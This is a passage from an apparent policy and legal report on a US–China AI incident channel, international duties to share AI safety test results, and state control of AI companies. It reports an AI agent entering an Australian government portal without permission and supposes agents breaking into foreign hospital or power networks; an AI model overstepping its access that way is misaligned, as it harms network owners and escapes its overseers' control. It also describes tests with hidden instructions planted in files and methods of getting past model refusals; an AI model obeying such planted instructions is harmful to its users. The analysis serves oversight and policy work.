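China's public summary of the September agreement did not list these subjects (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026), so they are best read as the American side's agenda. It is also uncertain how far the preparations had got. Bessent told reporters in September that the dialogue was established, but *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) reports that he said in November that the two countries were still establishing it.

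#### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its controls on advanced chips. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for the wider relationship, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

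Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had explained what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes a more concrete result, an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That would limit how the two countries use AI, but it would not require either to share information with the other.

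The Korea Times had read the September fact sheet as apparently placing the promised exchange at the leaders' meeting. On that reading, the two governments kept their promise, because Trump and Xi discussed AI in November. If the texts meant a working session of officials, evidence that it took place is missing. The governments had announced no separate date by 17 November. In their accounts of Shenzhen, KJZZ and Global Times mention neither such a session nor the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had expected. The leaders planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

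#### Is the channel a legal commitment?

China or the United States could try to argue that the September texts are a treaty. A treaty may consist of two related documents, and the passages on the channel in these two are almost identical. "Agreed to establish" is also the language of commitment, unlike "encourage" or "intend". If the 1978 communiqué could in principle have been an agreement, a fact sheet's form does not disqualify it.

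The circumstances suggest that the channel is a political commitment rather than a treaty. In Qatar v. Bahrain, ministers had signed one text that set out what each side accepted. Here, each government issued its own public statement, as part of a list of summit results that also included coal purchases and the loan of two pandas. The governments did not agree on a name for the subject, and the statements lack terms that lawyers would expect in a treaty, such as when it enters into force.

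Even if it were binding, the obligation would be to set up a channel, and neither text obliges anyone to use the channel. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made a separate agreement for each step. In a 1963 memorandum, they agreed to set up a direct communications link and specified its circuits and terminals. In a 1971 agreement, they undertook to "notify each other immediately" of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. For AI, the United States and China have publicly announced something like the 1963 memorandum, with less technical detail, but nothing like the 1971 agreement.

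#### What would trigger a warning?

The day after the fact sheet came out, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Officials and analysts have since given quite different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that enters websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

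The Medicare incident shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an American company's agent did to a Chinese statistics portal what OpenAI's agent did to the Australian one.

| Possible trigger | Would the United States warn China? |
|---|---|
| An incident that could threaten national security (Bessent, 20 September) | Doubtful, if the agent reached only statistics and file names |
| An "SI incident" or "AI incident" (the governments' texts) | Unclear, because neither government has defined the term |
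| A serious incident involving the notifying country's own models (Bessent, 10 November) | Depends on what "serious" means |
| Unauthorised access by an AI agent (Triolo) | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No |

Bessent's November version, in the fuller account by EconoTimes, concerns an incident involving a government's own models. That description fits an agent that an American company runs on its own servers, but it is less clear how it applies to a model that anyone can download. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, China might not know about the attack, and could deny that the model was still "its" model in any useful sense.

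Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, proposes distinguishing accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. The distinction matters because a government has an obvious reason to report an accident but little reason to report its own attack. She added that both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems, which implies that most other messages could go to officials.

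#### Who would send it?

Neither government has said who will staff the channel or what the recipient of an alert should do. Triolo thought it would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Engineers staffing the channel could ask each other which weakness an agent had used, but diplomats or military officers would be better placed to make clear that nobody had ordered an attack.

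Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents. If the victim of the Medicare intrusion had been Chinese and OpenAI had told nobody, an American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to report. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but the state government has no part in the channel. The Straits Times, in its September article on the alert system, called the private sector's absence a key weakness of the plan.

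#### What Trump will not share

Trump set a limit on the arrangement from the start. He has made it plain that he does not want to share America's technological lead with China, according to VOA. The Straits Times reports that in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the United States ahead. In Shenzhen he said he opposed strong regulations that would "control and suppress" the technology. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, concluded in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

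These positions are consistent as long as a warning reveals little about the model. "One of our agents entered your tax office's network this morning, and we have stopped it" reveals almost nothing, but an explanation of how the agent defeated the network's defences might reveal a lot. Chan suggested starting with limited technical information that contains no sensitive details. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Under a political commitment, each side can decide for itself whether information counts as a warning or an advance.

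#### What analysts expect

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who was among the more hopeful, thought the channel could become the first US–China mechanism made specifically for AI crises. He thought the two countries would need only to recognize their shared weaknesses, without having strategic trust. Named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side find out quickly what had happened and whether the other had intended it. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche also saw a danger that a technical accident could be mistaken for an attack. He stressed that the countries still lacked shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond.

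Others expected less. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House security official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve. In his view, China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder, but talks could still help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought a conversation about risks was the most realistic short-term aim. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought both countries could easily set up the mechanism but questioned whether they would use it effectively.

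Past experience supports Harjani's doubt. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The September texts do not require anyone to answer a call.

Sun's argument is nevertheless strong for one type of incident. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company and Chinese engineers notice, the American government has a strong interest in explaining immediately that it was an accident, even without a legal duty to do so. If the same agent gets in unnoticed, copies some files and leaves, the government gains much less from a call and may not want to admit what the model can do. China would then be least likely to receive the information through the channel, even though it would need it most.

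## Sharing evaluation results and safety research

The channel between Washington and Beijing is for incidents, so both governments could use it faithfully and never mention a worrying test result. Most of the older precedents have the same limit. The duties in the Corfu Channel judgment, the nuclear convention and the health regulations all arise from something that has happened, such as a radioactive release or an outbreak. When a company discovers in a test that its model can help someone plan an attack, no incident has occurred yet, and none may occur if the safeguards hold.

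The content is also more sensitive. A warning that a hospital model gives wrong doses is of little use to a criminal, but a report on which model helps most with making a nerve agent, and how testers got past its refusals, would save him a lot of work. A rival government could also learn from the report how far the developer had progressed.

The sensitivity of AI safety information doesn't depend only on which of the three kinds it is, though. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International*, sorts information by whether it is proprietary and whether a leak would help someone misuse AI or build more capable systems. By these criteria, the British and American institutes can share evaluation standards by default. The most sensitive group includes detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies, which are incident data, and, until release,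 the results of pre-release tests. After release, the institutes should decide case by case whether to share those results. Thurnherr considers what the two institutes have an interest in sharing, not what the law requires of their governments.

### A dangerous test result and the duty to prevent harm

One possible legal basis for a duty to share evaluation results is the customary duty to prevent cross-border harm. If an assessment reveals a risk of such harm, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles require the state to send the assessment to the states in danger. A test that finds a dangerous capability looks much like such an assessment, and an epidemic caused by using that capability would certainly have the physical consequences that the articles require.

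Even if the duty extends to AI, the comparison has weak points. Unlike a chemical plant, which can leak by itself, a model can contribute to an outbreak only if a person decides to make a pathogen. The developer's government might therefore say that the criminal creates the risk, but this is not very convincing if the government knows of the danger, since Albania had to warn about the mines regardless of who had laid them. Those mines were already in the water, however, while the risk from a model depends on who can use it. If the company keeps the model in its laboratory and guards it well, there may be no significant risk to report. The case for a warning is much stronger if the company is about to publish the weights, which nobody can recall afterwards.

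The articles also assume that a state can tell which of its neighbours are in danger. Someone with a chatbot could cause harm in any country, so the state would have to notify almost every government, or a central body that does not yet exist for AI.

The threshold of significant harm would limit the duty to unfavorable results. A government deciding whether its hospitals should buy an American model would also want to see the tests that the model passed, but the duty would not entitle it to them.

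The duty of due diligence provides even less basis for requiring states to share safety research. Suppose an American laboratory finds a reliable way to stop models from giving advice on pathogens. Due diligence might require the United States to make sure that American companies use the method, but a duty to give it to Chinese companies would go much further. The International Court of Justice said in its climate opinion that states need to pursue knowledge-sharing, but only about the environment.

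### Article 15 of the economic and social rights covenant

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers science in general, so it applies to AI without a strained reading. It recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The Covenant's parties undertake to respect the freedom needed for research, and they "recognize the benefits to be derived" from international contacts and cooperation in science. Article 2 also requires them to take steps towards fulfilling the Covenant's rights, both individually and through international cooperation.

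A state can "recognize" the benefits of cooperation without promising any particular exchange. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant expanded on the article in a 2020 comment, writing that international cooperation is essential because the gravest risks from science and technology, including autonomous weapons based on AI, cross borders. The comment is influential but not binding, and it does not say that a state must hand over test results.

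More than 170 states are parties to the Covenant, including China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea and Canada. The United States, which has the most frontier AI companies, signed in 1977 but has never ratified, so the Covenant does not bind it. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have not joined, so Singapore could not invoke it. A state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose before deciding whether to ratify, but withholding an evaluation would hardly defeat the Covenant's purpose.

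Between two parties, such as Japan and China, Article 15 is more useful for safety research than for evaluation results. If China forbade its scientists to publish on AI safety or to meet foreign colleagues, it would have to justify the restriction. But it could meet its duty to cooperate through conferences and joint papers without releasing a company's test results. The company could not use Article 15 to defend its secrecy, because the committee said in 2005 that the article's protection of authors' interests in their scientific work does not extend to companies.

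### The exchange clauses of two weapons treaties

Two disarmament treaties contain much firmer promises. In Article X of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for the peaceful use of biological agents. Article XI of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention contains a similar promise for chemistry. It also forbids the parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty and would impede peaceful trade and science. The United States, China and Singapore are parties to both treaties.

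As written, neither clause covers much AI safety information. An AI tool for designing vaccines arguably falls within Article X because it helps people use biology peacefully. A method that keeps a model from learning about pathogens is less clearly connected to peaceful use, and a test showing that a model helps with weapons has almost no connection to it.

The clauses show how a future AI treaty could combine a duty to exchange information with a duty to withhold it. Besides promising exchange, the Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and the two duties have been in tension for decades. The Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western states, coordinates export controls on materials that could be used to make chemical or biological weapons. Iran, Cuba and other developing countries have complained that such controls breach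 the promises of exchange, while the group's members answer that the controls carry out the ban on assistance. An AI treaty that promised the fullest possible exchange of safety research would probably start the same argument about computer chips and elicitation techniques (methods for drawing out a model's full capabilities).

The two treaties also have different institutions. The Chemical Weapons Convention created an organisation that trains chemists and supports laboratories in developing countries, so a state can point to programmes that carry out Article XI. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit. In 2022, 47 years after the convention entered into force, its parties were still setting up a working group to develop a mechanism for Article X. A clause on AI might be implemented as slowly if no body is created to organise the exchange.

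These promises were also part of a bargain in which states gave up a class of weapons and wanted assurance that they would not lose peaceful science too. States without frontier AI companies have less to offer in return for evaluation results, though they could agree to protect the results and to control the misuse of AI on their own territory.

### Which research rivals could share

A government that refuses to cooperate on AI safety will often say that its rivals would gain too much. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined when this is true. The 22 authors, who include Thurnherr, reviewed past cooperation on strategic technologies and current cooperation between the United States and China. They then chose four areas of research in which governments already cooperate or experts have called for it,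 and judged how far each was open to four risks:

1. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
2. It could help the rival catch up.
3. It could expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in power grids.
4. It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The first risk exists because safety and capability are hard to separate. For example, training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it both safer and more useful.

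| Research area | Advances capabilities | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification of claims about AI systems | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

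Protocols are the most suitable for sharing because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Bucknall and colleagues count common definitions of an AI incident as protocols, along with rules on who should receive which facts. Verification means confirming a claim, for instance that a developer trained a model on a certain dataset. The parties can agree beforehand what an inspector may learn, as the parties to the Open Skies Treaty did when they set the resolution of the cameras on observation flights.

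Evaluations are riskier to share because a good test draws out a model's best performance. The instruction to "think step by step" began as a way of getting better answers, and some developers have since built it into their models' standing instructions. A rival that receives a testing technique may likewise be able to use it to improve its own models. The risk also depends heavily on the subject of the test. Testing for false or biased content reveals few secrets, while testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks may require knowledge that a government guards.

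These ratings are judgements, and they leave out the benefits of cooperation. That omission matters because the safest information to share is often the least specific. Singapore would learn nothing about a particular model from a common definition of an incident. The study also concerns joint research more than sharing finished results. A rival that receives only a two-page summary from a government has no chance to plant a backdoor, although the summary could still expose a secret.

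Still, no area rates worse than "moderate", and Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals to avoid any area, even the riskier ones. If a state has a duty to consider requests in good faith, it would struggle to use this study to defend refusing to discuss AI safety at all, though it could use the study quite well to defend withholding a particular biological test.

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union, its Cold War rival, the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States could explain the devices without revealing how its weapons worked, and it was safer if Soviet weapons had them. Some AI safety methods may be similar, such as a technique that keeps a system from copying itself without human approval.

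### What the AI institutes test together

The international network of AI institutes shows what friendly governments share when no treaty obliges them to. Its members first tested models together in November 2024. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a second exercise, in which members examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, was the largest the network had run, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute.

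Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part in the third exercise, which was about AI agents. The United States, also a member of the network, is not listed as a participant, although the cybersecurity tests used software that its institute had written. The participants divided the work into two parts.

Singapore led the first part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The team gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, with simulated tools so that no real money or data could move. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. In English, the agents passed about 40% of the tasks. The best rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In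 an earlier exercise that tested conversations instead of agents, safety rates had reached about 99%.

That comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, that an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some tasks, if it could not use its tools. The two exercises also used different models and topics. Two other models judged the results and disagreed with human assessors on about 23% and 28% of them, usually because they were too lenient.

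The United Kingdom led the second part, in which two openly available models attempted 119 hacking puzzles from two public collections. The testers varied the settings to see which ones changed the score. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process made almost no difference. Faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

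The participants published much about their methods, including where the tasks came from, how they translated them, the settings and the pass rates, but they identified the models only as Models A to F. This suits an exercise whose stated aim was to improve testing, but a government cannot use the results to decide whether a product is safe. It also makes mistakes harder to check. Seah and colleagues write that Model E did worse when the testers made its answers more random and that Model F hardly changed, while UK AISI reports the reverse. The detailed data support Seah and colleagues' account, but an outsider trying to repeat the test would not know which models to use.

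Smaller groups of governments have named the models they tested. Bucknall and colleagues note that the American and British institutes published a joint report in December 2024 on their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1. Institutes also run smaller exercises, such as the joint evaluation Singapore AISI published with South Korea's institute on whether agents leak data.

The network has since concentrated on how to test. In early 2026, its open questions included what to share and what to withhold, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met again in Seoul that summer, as they completed their first guidance document. The guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers tests that software can mark,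 but leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. The omitted tests are the most likely to produce a result that another government urgently needs.

None of this is good evidence of a legal duty. The members describe their work as science and good practice, and NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

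### A foreign model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose Japan's AI institute tests a chatbot that an American company sells around the world through an interface. It finds that volunteers without laboratory training who use the chatbot correctly plan many more of the steps towards a biological weapon than volunteers who have only a search engine. Japan could share four things.

| What Japan could share | What it contains |
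|---|---|
| A warning | The model's name and version, the kind of danger, and a request to block the relevant answers |
| A summary of the result | How much the model helped, how certain the figure is, and which stage of the work it concerned, in general terms |
| The test method | The questions, the wording that got past the model's refusals, and the marking scheme |
| The raw outputs | The model's answers, word for word |

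The case for a warning is the strongest, and the company and the United States should receive it at once. Japan is not the source of the danger, so the customary duty to prevent harm falls mainly on the United States. A better basis for the warning is Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, in which the parties undertake to "consult one another" and cooperate in solving problems related to the convention's objective. A product that helps people make biological weapons is such a problem. However, Article V does not expressly oblige the state that discovers a problem to raise it. States have used formal meetings under Article V to make accusations, as Cuba did against the United States in 1997 and Russia did against the United States and Ukraine in 2022.

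The warning would also change the American legal position. The US government could no longer claim ignorance, and Article IV of the convention requires it to prevent anyone on its territory from developing biological weapons.

It is less clear that Japan should warn every other government on the same day. An attacker who learned the model's name would know which product to use, and the company can correct a model on its own servers, so a few days' delay would do other states little harm. If the company had published the weights, it could not correct the copies that people had already downloaded. Other governments would then need the warning immediately, for example to check orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

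A summary gives the American government something to assess, whereas a bare warning is easy to dismiss, particularly if it comes from a country with AI companies of its own. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's July 2026 post *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators report the purpose of the test, the version and settings of the model, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions. With a small group of volunteers, Japan's result could be just as uncertain. Good faith is a strong reason to send the summary to the United States, since consultation would mean little if Japan refused to say what it had found. Japan could share a version without details of the biology with the other members of the network, and publish it once the company had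 fixed the model.

The evaluation method is as useful to someone who wants to misuse the model as to someone who has to repair it or repeat the test. The Canadian AI Safety Institute would allow evaluators to send techniques for getting past safeguards securely to the developer or to government institutes such as the network's members, but not to publish them. Japan should perhaps withhold some test questions even from the developer, because if the developer trains the next version on the whole test, a good score will no longer show that the danger has gone. A third state has little claim to the method, because the warning and the summary already give it the information it needs to protect itself.

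There is little reason to circulate the raw outputs. If they contain workable instructions, giving them to a government with a secret weapons programme could breach the convention's ban on assistance. The American company probably does not need a copy from Japan either. Its servers produced the answers, so the institute can tell the company the time of the test and the account used. If American officials doubt the result, Japan could let a few cleared specialists read the answers in Tokyo without taking copies.

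If the developer were Chinese, the Biological Weapons Convention would apply in the same way, since China is also a party. Japan could send the same warning and summary, but it would have to be more careful about sharing the method, because China is outside the network and Bucknall and colleagues regard elicitation techniques as particularly sensitive between rivals. Japan might instead send a few failed questions that revealed no new technique and leave the developer to find the others.

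If the model is unreleased, the American company might have given Japan's institute early access on condition that the institute told nobody else. Japan could still report the danger to the company, and that might be enough if the company postponed the release. If the company released the model anyway, its contract would not excuse Japan from a treaty duty. But Article V leaves Japan so much choice about when and how to consult that a short silence would probably not breach it. If Japan broke the agreement, it might also lose early access to the company's next model. Thurnherr expects that companies may withhold information from an institute that passes it on too widely, if no law compels them to share it.

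## State control of national AI industries

An AI company can keep safety information from its government only as long as the law allows. The government can require reports, buy the company, give it orders, or forbid it to send information abroad. State control is a government's power over its AI companies, and it takes six main forms.

| Form | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Holds shares in a company or runs a laboratory itself | The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council, built the Falcon models |
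| Direction | Orders a company to do something | Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can make companies fill government orders first |
| Licensing | Requires permission before a company trains or releases a model | China requires a security assessment of public AI services that could influence opinion |
| Compulsory reporting | Makes companies tell officials about incidents or tests | California's SB 53 |
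| Secrecy law | Forbids people to disclose certain information | China's State Secrets Law |
| Export control | Requires permission before goods, software or know-how leave the country | The US rules on advanced chips |

These forms often overlap, but they do different things. Owning a whole company does not ensure that a government hears about its accidents, and a government could hear about every accident within days without owning any shares.

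One plausible view is that controlling an AI laboratory should strengthen a government's duty to share safety information, because the government knows more about the laboratory's dangers and answers for more of its conduct. But control also lets the government declare more of that information secret.

### Permanent sovereignty

A government might defend its control of an AI industry by invoking permanent sovereignty, a principle that developing countries promoted after the Second World War to regain control of mines and oilfields run by foreign companies. *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1803* (1962) declares that peoples and nations have a right to "permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources", which they must exercise for national development and the well-being of the people. The General Assembly adopted it by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to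 the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*.

The 1962 resolution was only a recommendation, but its central principle, permanent sovereignty over natural resources, has since become law. In 2005, the International Court of Justice described it as a principle of customary international law in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. However, an AI model is a company's product, often made with chips and data from several countries, and not a natural resource. The resolution therefore applies more naturally to raw materials used in a data centre, such as copper, than to the model itself.

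The Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1974, is broader than the 1962 resolution but has less legal weight. Article 2 gives every state full permanent sovereignty over "all its wealth, natural resources and economic activities", which include running an AI company. The Charter passed by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany voted against it, and France, Japan and Canada abstained. In a 1977 arbitration between Texaco and Libya, the arbitrator compared the support for the two resolutions. He accepted the 1962 text as a statement of customary international law but treated the disputed part of the Charter as a political declaration.

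The states that opposed the Charter mainly worried about compensation for foreign companies whose property a government took over. They accepted that a state may regulate companies on its own territory, which ordinary territorial sovereignty already allows. The United States can therefore license or even nationalise an AI laboratory without relying on a Charter it voted against. The UN General Assembly's December 1973 resolution *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* calls it an "inviolable principle" that every country may adopt the economic and social system it considers best for its development. This supports a free choice between private and state-owned AI laboratories.

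A state's control over its AI industry does not by itself entitle it to keep the industry's dangers secret. The two UN human rights covenants of 1966 let peoples dispose freely of their natural wealth, but "without prejudice to" obligations arising from international economic cooperation and international law. The United States is a party to one of these covenants and China to the other. Even the 1974 Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States requires states that share a natural resource to cooperate through "a system of information and prior consultations". This provision creates no duty for AI, because a frontier model is not a shared resource like a river, but it does show that the states most attached to permanent sovereignty thought such sovereignty compatible with a duty to inform.

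### When a laboratory's conduct is the state's

Attribution is the legal test for whether the conduct of a person or company counts as that of a state. The International Law Commission set out the rules for attribution in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from its 2001 articles on hazardous activities. Three of these attribution rules matter most for AI companies.

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the conduct of the state. Organs include ministries, courts, public agencies and the governments of states within a federation. A laboratory inside a ministry is therefore an organ, even if it also sells commercial products such as chatbots.

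A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when officials exceed their authority. In the Caire case of 1929, two Mexican officers had tried to extort money from a French citizen, failed, and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their official status and used the means it gave them. By the same reasoning, a state would be responsible if a ministry's engineer ran an AI agent against instructions. The articles on state responsibility do not mention machines, but it seems sensible to treat an agent as a tool of whoever runs it, so the state should also be responsible if a ministry's agent ignores a prompt.

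Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. If a private railway company has police powers, the state is responsible for how its officers use them but not for how the company sells tickets. Similarly, if the law authorised a private firm to decide which AI models may go on sale, and the firm hid a dangerous result while making such a decision, the state would be responsible. An AI developer that only builds and sells models exercises no governmental authority, even if the state owns it.

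Article 8 covers people and companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. International law generally treats a company as separate from its shareholders, including government shareholders. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal applied this principle when a state-owned Iranian oil company seized another company's property. It found no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure, so it did not attribute the seizure to Iran. In other cases, the tribunal found Iran responsible because the state had used its control of a company to achieve a particular result.

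#### The effective control test

The Bosnian Genocide case of 2007 shows how demanding Article 8 is. Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men after taking the town of Srebrenica in July 1995. Bosnia argued that the government in Belgrade was responsible. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support and paid some of their officers' salaries.

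This was not enough to attribute the massacre to Belgrade. The Court first asked whether the Bosnian Serb forces depended so completely on Belgrade that they were merely its instrument and could be treated as a state organ. It found that they had too much autonomy. It then asked whether Belgrade had given instructions for the massacre or had "effective control" of it. A claimant must prove one of these for each operation in which the violations occurred, so general control over a group is not enough. The Court found that some members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without instructions from Belgrade.

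A government that owns an AI company, appoints its board and pays its engineers has general control of the company. But if one of the company's agents breaks into a foreign hospital's network, the intrusion is attributable to the government only if the government ordered or effectively controlled that operation. A minister's order to try the agent on foreign networks would meet this test, but approval of the company's annual research budget would not.

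The ICJ nevertheless held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide. Serbia had more influence over the killers than any other state party to the Genocide Convention and could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, yet it did nothing. The Court required proof only that Serbia had means of trying to stop the massacre and "manifestly refrained from using them", not that it would certainly have succeeded.

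Although the ruling is only an analogy for AI, it distinguishes between two claims. Singapore must show that an agent's conduct is attributable to the other state if it complains that the agent broke into its hospital. It doesn't have to show this if its complaint is that the other government knew and stayed silent, because the silence is the government's own conduct. Owning a company may also give a government influence that it must use to prevent harm, even when the company's conduct isn't attributable to the state.

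### How governments learn what companies know

Albania's duty to warn in Corfu Channel depended on what it knew, so how information reaches officials matters legally. Officials cannot rely on state ownership of an AI company to inform them, since a shareholder may see only the accounts. Through licensing, they learn about a model before its release, but not necessarily about later faults. A government's own testers can find dangers directly, and because a public AI institute is normally an organ of the state, the government would find it hard to deny knowing the institute's results.

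The most direct way for a government to get safety information is to require developers to report it, but a government can also end that requirement quickly. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

By December 2026, laws in the EU, California, New York and China covered at least some AI incidents.

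| Law | What companies must report | To whom | How fast | Passing reports to foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code | Allowed under a confidentiality arrangement |
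| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No duty; officials may inform the US federal government |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty |
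| China's cybersecurity incident measures (from November 2025) | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of severity | Usually the provincial cyberspace authority | Usually 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | No duty |

The EU's code of practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The period begins when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that is slow to connect its model with an accident can report it later. Signatories also send the AI Office reports on each model's risks, including evaluation results. American companies must comply with the EU's AI Act if they sell models in Europe, but the Act generally does not cover research on models that are not yet on the market. The Act might therefore not have covered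 the internal model that entered Australia's Medicare portal, even if the portal had been French.

SB 53 goes further on unreleased models in one respect, requiring large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But its definition of an incident is narrow. An agent that copied files abroad without hurting anyone would count only in special circumstances, such as when it deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

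China has the shortest reporting deadlines, but its measures concern harm to networks and data. One reporting threshold is a leak of more than a million people's personal information. A model that gives doctors wrong doses has not caused a cybersecurity incident in the ordinary sense, and an agent that damages only a hospital in Singapore may not have caused one that Chinese law covers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also let regulators inspect providers and ask about training data and algorithms. Officials must keep any secrets they obtain this way confidential.

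#### Passing reports abroad

None of these laws requires officials to pass an incident report to a foreign government. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Article 78 lets the European Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators where necessary, if they have made an arrangement that protects it adequately. Singapore could negotiate such an arrangement and then ask for reports about an American model. But Article 78 only permits these exchanges, so the EU could still decline.

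SB 53 allows California's officials to send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The law does not require them to inform the federal government, which conducts American diplomacy. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary. Foreign governments will be able to read it, but it will come too late to serve as a warning and will not identify the products involved.

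The United States might still be responsible for what California does with a report. In 1999 the ICJ ordered the United States to try to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, and stated that the governor of Arizona had to comply with the country's international commitments. If officials in Sacramento knew that an agent was still inside a Singaporean hospital's network and did nothing, their inaction would be American conduct under Article 4. Whether their knowledge would also count as American knowledge is less settled, because the articles deal with conduct. The better answer is that it should, because otherwise a federal state could avoid a duty to warn by having companies report only to its provinces.

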